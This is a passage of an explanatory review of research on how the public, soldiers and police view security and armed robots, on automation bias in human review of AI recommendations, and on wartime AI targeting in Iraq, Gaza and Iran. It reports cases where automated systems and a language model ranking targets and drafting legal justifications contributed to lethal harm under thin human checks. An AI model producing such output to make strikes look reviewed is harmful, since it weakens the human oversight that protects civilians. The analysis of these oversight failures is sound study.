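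Participants were least sure about who or what was in control. Some assumed that an operator steered the robot, others that it followed fixed instructions, and some wondered whether it could decide to act by itself. They feared errors when they imagined the robot making decisions, such as a malfunction that led it to pick out an innocent person. If they imagined a human in charge, they feared what that person might use it for, so a human operator reassures only those who trust the operator.

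Participants also disagreed about who could be trusted to operate the robots. One man preferred the government to private companies, which he thought would answer to paying clients instead of the people the robot watched. A woman in Tacoma, Washington, where Manuel Ellis had died in police custody, would not give such robots to the local police or immigration authorities. Marcu and colleagues recommend telling the public how autonomous a robot is and who operates it. They cite research on healthcare robots, in which people trusted a remotely operated robot more when they could see the operator. However, identifying the operator could reduce trust among people who fear the operator's organisation.

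### Whom the robot would protect, and whom it might harm

Many participants expected a visible patrol robot to deter thieves and bring human help faster. They accepted it most readily in places where they already expected security, such as airports and large events. One man, when asked whether a robot in a car park would make him feel more secure, answered "maybe", explaining that it might photograph and report a thief.

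The same robot could also make a place seem dangerous. Another participant said that if she saw one in a car park, she would wonder, "did something happen here?" She reasoned that nobody would pay for such an expensive machine unless there had been a crime. Someone else thought that one or two robots would be normal but many would be suspicious. A city that adds more robots to reassure people could therefore alarm them, even if the robots worked perfectly.

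Women in the study said they would feel safer with a security robot than with a male guard who might harass or attack them. One said she would be more afraid of a human guard in a dark car park than of a machine, because the machine "doesn't have any intentions". Another disliked the idea of a robot searching her by touch but reasoned that it would have no desire to grope her. A woman with a foreign accent worried more about being attacked than about cameras recording her.

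These are good reasons for preferring a robot to a particular kind of guard, but they depend on what participants believed about control. The K5 allows remote monitoring, so the person watching a woman through its cameras may have the intentions that the machine lacks. The robot would remove the risk that a guard touches her, but an operator could still follow her on a screen.

Participants also asked whose safety the robot would serve. One accepted a robot at a playground by day, when it could protect children, but thought it might report homeless people sleeping in the park at night. The same participant feared that residents could program a patrol robot to harass people of colour, and thought of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man whom white residents of a Georgia neighbourhood chased and killed while he was jogging. Others worried that software would treat a headscarf as suspicious or reproduce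 its designers' prejudices in less obvious ways.

Even protection that everyone welcomes may address the wrong danger. Marcu and colleagues note that strangers abduct children from public places only a few hundred times a year in the United States, while about one child in seven suffers abuse or neglect each year, typically by family members or other trusted adults. A playground robot could make parents feel safer while doing almost nothing about the greater risk. Interviews also cannot establish whether patrol robots reduce crime.

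Seventeen people are too few to show how common any of these views are. The interviews are more useful for explaining how one person can see a robot as protection and another as a threat, and for finding concerns that a questionnaire might have missed. They took place during the protests that followed police killings of Black Americans, and many participants were thinking about those events. Marcu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made racial injustice more prominent in the interviews than in another year.

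### Trust in a robot guard that uses force

In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed 200 people recruited online a video of an autonomous guard robot dealing with three visitors. The robot carried a non-lethal device for keeping out unauthorised people and used it on one of the visitors, whereas the robots in the photographs stood still and hurt nobody. The researchers deliberately left some uncertainty about the incident so that viewers would have to decide how much to trust the robot.

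Women judged the robot more trustworthy than men did. This fits the reasons women gave in the interviews, although the video's viewers were not choosing between a robot and a male guard. However, Marcu and colleagues describe one experiment that found no significant effect of gender on trust, and another in which people considered security robots that seemed male more useful and acceptable in the role. If women prefer robots because they are unlike male guards, masculine features could make a robot seem more competent but less reassuring.

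Related experiments varied the viewer, the robot or the description of it:

| Experiment | What differed between participants | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gallimore and colleagues, 2019 | Gender | Trust in a guard robot that used a non-lethal device |
| Lyons, Nam and colleagues, 2020 | Personality and expectations of automation | Trust, and wish to see such robots in public and military settings |
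| Lyons, Vo and colleagues, 2021 | The robot's reliability and stated social intent | Trust, trustworthiness and willingness to endorse its use |
| Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024 | The robot's authority to decide and its benevolence | Trust, trustworthiness and wish to use it |

In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed 316 people a two-minute video of a robot that had both the means and the authority to harm a person. More extroverted and more agreeable viewers trusted the robot more and favored its use more. This matters when a city invites residents to try out a robot, because outgoing people are probably more likely to come.

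In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots*, Lyons, Vo and colleagues (2021) studied a security robot's reliability and its stated intentions towards people. Marcu and colleagues report in their review of the field that people see robots as more trustworthy when they do their job successfully, and trust security robots more when their intent is clear. Reliability is a sound reason for trust if it has been measured in street-like conditions, but a statement of good intentions is a much weaker reason because any owner can attach one to any robot.

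Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, came closest to addressing human control by varying how much authority the robot had to make decisions. Like the earlier experiments, theirs asked about trust and use, which are different from feeling safe. A person may trust a robot to stop intruders, and want one outside a military base, but still not want to be the visitor whose pass it fails to recognise. Someone watching a video of the robot also doesn't face that risk.

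### Politeness and obedience

Inbar and Meyer compared polite and impolite peacekeeping robots. Marcu and colleagues report that people in the study saw the polite robots as friendlier, fairer and less intimidating, and thought they behaved more appropriately.

The finding about fairness deserves some caution because courtesy does not make a robot's decisions more accurate. Human officers can also seem fairer when they explain themselves and show respect, and a courteous robot may really treat people better in that sense. But a robot that politely turned away every visitor with a foreign name would still be discriminating, and its politeness might make the discrimination harder to notice.

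Agrawal and Williams studied whether people followed a robot guard's directions. According to the summary by Marcu and colleagues, how aggressive people found the robot had little influence on whether they complied, but those who disobeyed rated it as less safe. Measuring only compliance would have missed this difference. It is also unclear what caused it. Some people may have disobeyed because the robot frightened them and they wanted to get away, while others may have become nervous only after disobeying, because they could not predict how the robot would react.

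Marcu and colleagues describe another experiment in which only half the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions. In a further experiment they describe, people cheated slightly more with a robot authority present than with a human one, and felt less guilty about it. A robot can evidently exert some authority without a person beside it, but probably less than a human guard would.

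Obedience is a doubtful measure of a police robot's success. A person may comply out of respect, out of fear or because they think an officer is watching through the camera. Only compliance out of respect would show public trust in the robot. Marcu and colleagues also note that if someone hijacked a police robot, bystanders would have no way of telling whether an order came from the police or a criminal, so they would risk either obeying the criminal or disobeying a lawful order.

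### Driving Spot in a shopping mall

The best evidence on direct contact comes from *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot*, by Park, Van de Zande and colleagues, although the robot in the study was not doing security work. Over ten weeks in the summer of 2025, visitors to an American shopping mall drove Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, around obstacles in an area decorated as a factory, home, hospital or disaster site. The median drive lasted three and a half minutes. Before and after driving, 753 people aged eight and over rated how comfortable they would be if they encountered a robot in five settings, and how well the robot would work there.

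The table gives the average rating before the drive, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average change afterwards.

| Setting | Comfort before | Change | Suitability before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4.03 | +0.21 | 4.02 | +0.15 |
| Office | 3.66 | +0.19 | 3.41 | +0.29 |
| Outdoors or disaster | 3.42 | +0.46 | 4.20 | +0.08 |
| Hospital | 3.39 | +0.23 | 3.32 | +0.22 |
| Home | 3.31 | +0.21 | 3.23 | +0.33 |

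Ratings rose in every setting, but always by less than half a point. Comfort increased most outdoors and at disaster sites. Before driving the robot, people had thought it very suitable for work in those places but had been much less comfortable about meeting it there. Park and colleagues suggest that images of robot dogs as military or police machines may explain the gap. Another possible reason is that nobody expects to feel comfortable at a disaster site, even without a robot. People can think a robot is right for a job and still not want to meet it, and the same may be true of people who support using police robots in dangerous situations.

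Driving Spot made people like it, at least for a while. Almost three-quarters of drivers said they felt excited, while 12 percent felt nervous and 5 percent scared. Some said afterwards that they would like a robot for play or companionship, which few had mentioned before.

It is less clear how much of the change came from driving the robot. Everyone in the study drove it, so there was no comparison group that spent the same few minutes watching a film about Spot or playing a different game. The participants had queued to drive a robot, so they were probably already curious about robots, and they gave their second set of answers straight after an enjoyable experience, with friendly staff nearby. Park and colleagues did not contact them again. Visitors who had watched others drive while waiting were no more comfortable before their own turn than those who had not, which suggests that merely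 seeing a robot does little to make people more comfortable. This matters for patrol robots, because passers-by see them but almost never control them.

The study did not ask about police or security work, and its result may not apply there. A visitor who drives Spot decides where it goes and can make it stop, as an officer operating a police robot can, but a person who meets a police robot has no such control. New York's police also used a Boston Dynamics robot dog, called Digidog, and many residents reacted with alarm instead of excitement. The difference in reaction probably has more to do with who controlled the robot, and why, than with how it walked.

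Women were less comfortable than men in all five settings before the drive, and the difference remained afterwards for homes, hospitals and disaster sites. Women in the Taiwanese survey were also slightly less favourable to robots in authority. These results are consistent with women preferring a robot guard to a man in a dark car park, because those women were comparing two kinds of guard. Their preference does not show that women generally like robots more than men do.

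Park and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people found a four-legged robot safer and easier to approach when it showed signs of human control, such as a leash or a service vest. People also judged submissive behaviour safer than dominant behaviour. A police department could easily use both findings, but a leash reassures people by suggesting that someone nearby is in charge. If the operator is in a distant control room, or the robot is patrolling by itself, the leash would give a false impression of human control.

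### People with reason to fear the police

Whether a robot makes people feel safer probably depends on what they expect to happen when it calls the police. A quick police response may be the robot's main benefit for someone who has been robbed, but its main danger for someone whom officers have repeatedly stopped without cause. Studies of public attitudes have reached people who have been stopped this way much less well than they have reached robbery victims.

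None of the 17 people Marcu and colleagues interviewed was Black or older than 64. The researchers say the sample probably also lacked undocumented immigrants, and suggest that recruiting online may have excluded some people. They stopped interviewing when new conversations produced no new themes. This common rule in interview research can show only that they had heard the range of views among the kinds of people they recruited. Participants spoke with concern about violence against Black Americans, but they were describing what might happen to others.

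Schiff and colleagues compared Black respondents with everyone else. Black respondents were less supportive of crime prediction relative to the review of police misconduct, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. There was no such difference in trust, willingness to pay or willingness to share data. With four answers to compare, one borderline result could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the assumption that Black Americans as a group reject predictive policing, but it doesn't show that they are content with it either.

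Race is also a poor substitute for experience of the police, since many Black Americans have had no serious trouble with them and some white Americans have. Schiff and colleagues weighted their sample to represent likely voters, which leaves out most non-citizens and gives little weight to people who have given up on politics. The Taiwanese survey reached most of its respondents on landlines, so it would have missed people without a home. Park and colleagues recorded their visitors' age, gender and familiarity with robots, but not their race or their experience of the police.

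A better study would recruit people who live where the police plan to use a robot, ask about their past contact with officers and let them interact with the robot in its intended role. It would record whether they felt safer separately from whether they liked the robot or followed its instructions. It would also include people who sleep in the parks and car parks that such robots patrol, since they would encounter the robot most often.

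## Studies of soldiers, police officers and the supervision of machines

An army or a police department can promise human control only if its people are willing and able to exercise it. Soldiers and police officers have more at stake than most of the public, because a robot may face danger in their place and they may have to answer for what it does. Researchers have surveyed them about how much control they want to keep, and have run experiments to test whether people given that control correct a machine's mistakes.

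### Soldiers, policymakers and roboticists in 2007

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, by Moshkina and Arkin, used an online survey to make an early comparison of insiders with the public. Arkin was then designing an "artificial conscience" for robots, with US Army funding, and later argued that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. By October 2007, 430 people had completed the survey. Of these, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and 116 had none of the three.

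Respondents judged a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and a robot that made its own decisions, including whether to use lethal force. The table shows the share who found each acceptable, averaged over six roles ranging from reconnaissance to direct combat.

| Respondents | Human soldier | Robot controlled by a soldier | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 73% | 51% |
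| Policymaking experience | 92% | 82% | 62% |
| Military experience | 87% | 79% | 55% |
| Robotics research experience | 86% | 74% | 53% |
| None of these | 80% | 70% | 43% |

Acceptance fell in every group as control moved from the person to the machine, and the larger drop came when the soldier gave up the controls. When other questions mentioned taking human life, 33 percent of all respondents accepted the autonomous robot. Acceptance was again higher among people with military experience (44 percent) than among the public (25 percent).

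Acceptance of autonomous robots depended heavily on their role. Among respondents, 85 percent accepted them for reconnaissance but only 30 percent for crowd control, where 78 percent accepted human soldiers. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people object more when a robot may use force against non-combatants. Crowd control is also the role closest to police work, so acceptance of robots on a battlefield may be weak evidence that people would accept armed robots at a demonstration.

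The survey also asked who would be responsible for a lethal mistake. If a soldier controlled the robot, 89 percent held the soldier significantly responsible and about 40 percent the designer. For an autonomous robot, 77 percent blamed senior commanders, 71 percent the designer, 58 percent politicians and 41 percent the robot itself. This willingness to blame several parties does not refute Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be blamed for such a machine's actions, since people can blame someone unfairly. Respondents with military experience blamed designers and commanders almost equally, which could leave each group expecting the other to answer for a mistake.

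Fifty-nine percent of respondents accepted a limit on human control, agreeing that a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order from a person. Sixteen percent strongly disagreed.

The participants were volunteers, and many had seen the survey advertised in robotics newsletters or news magazines. Another 87 people gave incomplete answers, and 43 percent of them stopped at the first questions about lethal roles. If they stopped because the subject disturbed them, as Moshkina and Arkin suspect, the survey overstates acceptance. The decline in acceptance from soldier to autonomous robot is more reliable than any single percentage, because the same people judged all three.

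### Officers and cadets since 2023

For *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The services draw their future generals and admirals from these colleges. Each officer read nine scenarios about a war with a similarly powerful enemy and rated how much they would trust a new AI technology as a partner. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its accuracy, its use and who oversaw it.

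Officers trusted the technology more when it did not use lethal force, when a person supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. Their trust fell sharply when it used lethal force autonomously. They also weighed civilian casualties, the protection of their own troops, mission success and compliance with international law. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from "strike systems without a human to hold accountable". For this officer, greater accuracy could partly make up for the lack of an accountable person, which is a more flexible position than opposing such systems on principle.

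A lack of oversight lowered trust even when officers read that China or Russia was adopting the same kind of technology. In polls of the American public, mentioning a rival raised support for building AI weapons. The two results are compatible because an officer may want the country to have a weapon without wanting to fight beside it.

A month later, nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities to become officers, took the same survey. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept a machine that misidentified targets, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Junior officers are also more likely than generals to supervise the machines directly. Lushenko does not attribute the difference to misplaced optimism, but the survey cannot show whether the cadets will become more cautious with experience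 or their generation will remain more trusting. Neither sample represents the American military as a whole.

### Police officers and their robots

In May 2025, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,194 police officers in a provincial capital in northern China for *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing*. The officers watched two 30-second simulated videos. One showed a friendly humanoid "service robot" comforting a girl who had lost her parents. The other showed a "crime-fighting robot" that met a suspicious person in a dark alley, recognised faces and gathered intelligence.

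Officers answered the same seven questions about each robot on a six-point scale. The average was about 4.5 for the service robot, which helps lost children, and 4.6 for the crime-fighting robot. The difference was too consistent to be due to chance, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it was small. All the officers seem to have watched the service robot's video first, so the order could account for some of the difference. Officers who liked one robot usually liked the other, and the results do not show that Chinese police support robots only for fighting crime.

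Officers were more favourable if they knew more about AI, had more training in it, thought their organisation supported its use or were more confident in their own authority. These and the other factors in the analysis explained less than a fifth of the variation in support. Chen and colleagues could not check whether the respondents, who were invited through internal police chat groups, were typical of the city's force. They think the government's promotion of surveillance technology may help explain the high ratings. Answers were anonymous, but some officers may have hesitated to criticise a technology that their superiors favour.

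American officers have sounded less enthusiastic. In *Exploring Law Enforcement Officers' Expectations and Attitudes About Communication Robots*, Fan, Korivand and colleagues (2024) collected written answers from 37 officers and held focus groups with 14. The officers generally had little trust in robots that would speak with the public, although most thought such robots could make police communication more effective. They may have liked the idea but doubted the machines would work well enough. Fan and colleagues recommend making the robots more accurate and educating the public about them.

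Several of the same researchers got a much better result with a robot that officers could drive. In *Analyzing Human-Robot Trust in Police Work Using a Teleoperated Communicative Robot*, Bordbar, Salehzadeh and colleagues studied officers from four Alabama agencies who took a communication course, then steered a small robot with a game controller and talked to people through its screen and speakers. Afterwards, the 37 officers with usable data rated their trust at 5.43 out of 7.

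The Alabama study did not measure this kind of trust before the training, so it cannot show that the training increased it. A separate measure of negative attitudes towards robots' influence on society fell from 4.11 to 3.78, which could be due to chance. The trust questions also covered things such as whether the robot and its controls were dependable, so an officer could rate a reliable remote-controlled robot highly and still distrust one that made its own decisions.

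The American officers had practical priorities for the robot's design. Two-thirds rated battery life as very important, while 43 percent said a human appearance was unimportant. The Chinese videos, by contrast, featured humanoid robots.

### The people who build the software

Machine-learning researchers, a different kind of insider, know how such systems fail but do not face the dangers that an armed robot might spare a soldier. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

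Of the researchers surveyed, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent for military logistics. The researchers distinguished between military uses of AI much as the public does. If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Saying this in a survey is easier than resigning, but protest by researchers has had an effect. After about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018, the company decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used software to analyse images.

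The researchers also had little confidence in the military. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States gave the US military 0.73 for trust to develop and use AI in the public interest. The American public gave it 1.56 in a similar survey in 2018. Some of the researchers' opposition to the weapons may therefore come more from distrust of the military than from objections to the technology.

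These results are not directly comparable with the 53 percent of roboticists who accepted autonomous robots in 2007, because Moshkina and Arkin averaged over roles that included reconnaissance, while Zhang and colleagues asked about developing weapons that kill. Only 17 percent of the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and their views may have changed since 2019.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

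Human supervision can fail, although officers who prefer supervised machines assume that it works. One cause is automation bias, or too much trust in the machine, which leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, the supervisor acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by firing at an airliner that the software has labelled as hostile. In an *error of omission*, the supervisor does nothing because no alarm has sounded, even though a missile is visible on the screen.

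The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even though they have good reason to think it better than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. In the Patriot shootings of 2003, by contrast, a habit of relying on the automatic settings helped cause the deaths.

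Researchers cannot tell from a single mistake whether someone relies on a machine too much or too little. A person who follows a machine that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes make a mistake, but may be relying on it sensibly. Researchers have to compare how often people follow a machine with how often they should.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested reliance on an AI adviser among 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

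After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten more aircraft. The picture was partly obscured, and they had only seven or ten seconds. They gave a first answer, received a recommendation and then kept or changed their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI system or a human analyst, described to participants as extensively tested or still being tested, and was randomly right or wrong. In some rounds, participants received no recommendation, for comparison.

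Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on the AI to rise and then fall with people's background in the subject, meaning their knowledge of AI, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it. As predicted, people with the least background were slightly averse to the AI, those with a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident. A short introduction to AI could therefore make operators less careful, unless it also teaches them how the system fails.

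The evidence is weakest for the most knowledgeable people. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the sample probably included few experts. Horowitz and Kahn also did not randomly assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who study it may have been more careful to begin with.

### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample aged 25 or younger who had attended university. To see whether people corrected the AI, they looked only at the five easier rounds, in which every participant could have found the right answer from the picture.

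The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When Kahn and colleagues considered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, they estimated that the cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

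The cadets also reacted more sensibly to information about the adviser. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a person or a machine. How well the adviser had been tested made almost no difference to the young members of the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is close to chance. People who cannot do a task themselves have good reason to take advice. The statistical analysis controlled for practice scores, but it could not control for every difference between the cadets, who earned course credit for taking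 part, and the members of the public, who had answered an online survey three years earlier.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the rounds, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets played a total of 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round had an AI adviser, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it must include many in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. In those rounds, cadets who were right and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment gives better evidence about automation bias, because a person who switched to a wrong answer clearly followed the AI's advice.

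Even so, a real operator may be easier to mislead than these participants were. The participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas an operator who approves targets that software has picked sees the software's answer first and may never form an independent one. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, so it did not measure whether participants would notice an aircraft that the AI had missed.

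### Face recognition on London streets

For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray (2019) watched officers do this kind of work. In the six trials they observed, cameras scanned passers-by for anyone on a list of wanted people.

Of the 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray could assess, officers rejected 16 as not credible. They decided to act on the other 26, but lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that eight of those stopped were correct matches and 14 were not.

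The human check prevented some wrongful stops. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, which nobody could verify, the officers caught slightly more than half of the 30 known errors, which is better than many critics of human oversight would expect. Yet almost two-thirds of the people they stopped were the wrong ones, because so many of the alerts were false.

The technology appears to have improved greatly since then. The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, when the cameras scanned more than three million faces and helped officers make 962 arrests. If most of the arrests followed separate alerts, only about one alert in a hundred was false, compared with at least a third in the trials that Fussey and Murray observed. The share of alerts that were false is a better measure than the number of errors per face scanned, which would be tiny for almost any system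 because hardly anyone who walks past is on the list. Independent observers would still have to confirm the improvement, and the police count does not include wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise.

Officers can also correct a mistaken stop. The person stopped loses time and may feel humiliated, but can show an identity card and leave. An air strike cannot be undone, so the person approving it has to catch any error beforehand.

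### Seven wrong actions in a hundred

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects three of the wrong ones and approves everything else. Of the 97 actions that go ahead, seven are wrong, so the review has reduced the share of wrong actions from 10 percent to about 7 percent. A person has also approved each of those seven, and respondents to the 2007 survey overwhelmingly blamed the person in control.

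The number of wrong actions equals the number of recommendations multiplied by the share that are wrong and the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. In the first case, this is 100 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 7. The table shows how the result changes under other conditions. All the figures are invented, including the effect of time on the reviewer's success.

| Conditions | Recommendations | Wrong ones | Errors caught | Wrong actions approved |
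|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Twice as much time for each check | 100 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Three times the workload, same reviewer | 300 | 30 | 10% | 27 |
| Better software | 100 | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |
| Better software, less attentive reviewer | 100 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
| Better software, five times the workload | 500 | 10 | 10% | 9 |

A heavier workload brings more errors and leaves reviewers less time to find each one. In this example, tripling the workload almost quadruples the number of wrong actions. An agency could prevent this by hiring more reviewers or limiting the number of recommendations, but either choice would give up some of the speed it bought the software for.

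Better software helps far more than a slightly better reviewer, as long as the agency doesn't use the software much more. In the last row, the software makes a fifth as many mistakes per recommendation as in the starting case, but the total number of wrong actions rises from seven to nine. An official could truthfully say that the system had become much more accurate even though its errors harmed more people.

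The less attentive reviewer in the table is realistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a review reporting that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. More accurate software can therefore reduce total errors while making the human check less useful.

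So far the reviewer has rejected no correct recommendations. If the reviewer also rejected nine of the 90 correct ones, 88 actions would go ahead, and seven of them, about 8 percent, would be wrong. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but would also let every wanted person walk past. Police and military agencies need to record both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, because a low number of wrongful stops or strikes could come from careful checking or from a reviewer who rejects almost everything.

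Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two work independently. If each catches 30 percent of the errors without seeing the other's decision, about five of the 10 get through instead of seven. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and trusts it, seven may still get through. Kahn and colleagues report that the designs that best counter automation bias require people to verify the output themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An agency could test its own reviewers by mixing known errors into training exercises and counting how many they catch.

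## Reports from war on AI targeting and autonomous weapons

An army can plant known errors in an exercise and count how many its reviewers catch, but in war nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. The evidence from war therefore comes from official inquiries, leaks, testimony and journalism, and governments control much of it. Four cases have enough evidence to compare with people's expectations: American Patriot missile batteries in 2003, the Israeli system Lavender in Gaza, American targeting software in the 2026 war with Iran, and drones in Ukraine.

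### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot case is the best documented in official records. During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army used Patriot to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The system also exchanged coded signals with aircraft to identify friendly ones.

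At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to The Register (2004), the battery had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. In a second incident, a Patriot battery killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White as he flew back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, apparently after misidentifying his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists his death as following "approval to fire", so a person seems to have authorised that shot.

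Official accounts of the Tornado's loss differ on what was to blame. US Central Command blamed a fault in the jet's transponder, which answers identification signals. It said that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing rules, as Aerospace Daily & Defense Report recorded. A British defence minister also cited the failed identification system, but added that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the jet. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that the Army had spent 12 years training Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had declined.

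The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found three shortcomings. The identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries were badly connected to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so its findings support the view that automation contributed to the deaths, but not that it was the only cause. The panel criticised Patriot's design as suited to heavy missile attacks and a poor match for this war, which is a narrower criticism than SpaceNews reported when it summarised the report as finding that Patriot had too much autonomy.

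The mismatch arises because even very rare errors matter when almost everything a system scans is harmless, as with face recognition in a crowd. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The two mistaken shootings amount to only about one per 20,000 missions. But if the nine missiles and the two aircraft were the only targets, two of the 11 things Patriot fired at, or 18 percent, were friendly.

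Patriot also protected people. The panel judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine incoming missiles killed anyone in the coalition forces or damaged their property. The panel called the missile defence a substantial success but still recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described the software Lavender in the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with militants, and that people with high scores became potential targets. The list of potential targets reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at one point. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, adds that the data behind the system also included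 some civil defence workers. If the software treated these workers as examples of militants, it would have given high scores to others like them.

The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the people marked were errors. Early in the war it nevertheless gave sweeping approval to use the lists, without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. One source, in the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

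If these figures are right, a full list would have contained about 3,700 people marked by mistake. One officer would need about 206 hours, or five working weeks, to check all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each, and about three years to check them for ten minutes each. The sources did not claim that the army attacked everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

The error rate also leaves out many of the people in danger. ScheerPost's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official Targeted* (2024) reports that officers made these brief checks before the army bombed suspects' houses. An attack on a correctly identified fighter at home could still kill his family and neighbours. Their risk depended on where the army attacked, what weapon it used and how many civilian deaths commanders would accept, and a more accurate list would not change any of these.

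The Israeli army said in a statement to CNN that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, but it did not deny that Lavender existed, according to GZERO Media. The army also said that computer-generated data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to an opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

Part of this dispute may be about words. If an officer formally accepts a name that the software proposed, the army can say that a person identified the target, while the officer may feel that he only approved the software's selection. Both descriptions could fit a 20-second check. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would be much better evidence than either side's description. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, cited the 37,000 names at a congressional hearing in September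 2026, but repeating the figure did not make it better supported.

### The United States in Iran

American officials have openly said they used AI to help select targets in Iran. The main system, the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence in one program. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

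Reports disagree about what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did within Maven. Katie Livingstone wrote in Air Force Times that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Someone who reads a ranked list still has to decide whether to attack, but the order affects which targets that person examines first. A legal justification written by software may also make an attack look as though a lawyer has checked it.

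The pace is better documented. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Feldstein testified that the Pentagon had reported more than 3,000 in the first week, and Mother Jones puts the total at 13,000 by the ceasefire, which came after 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

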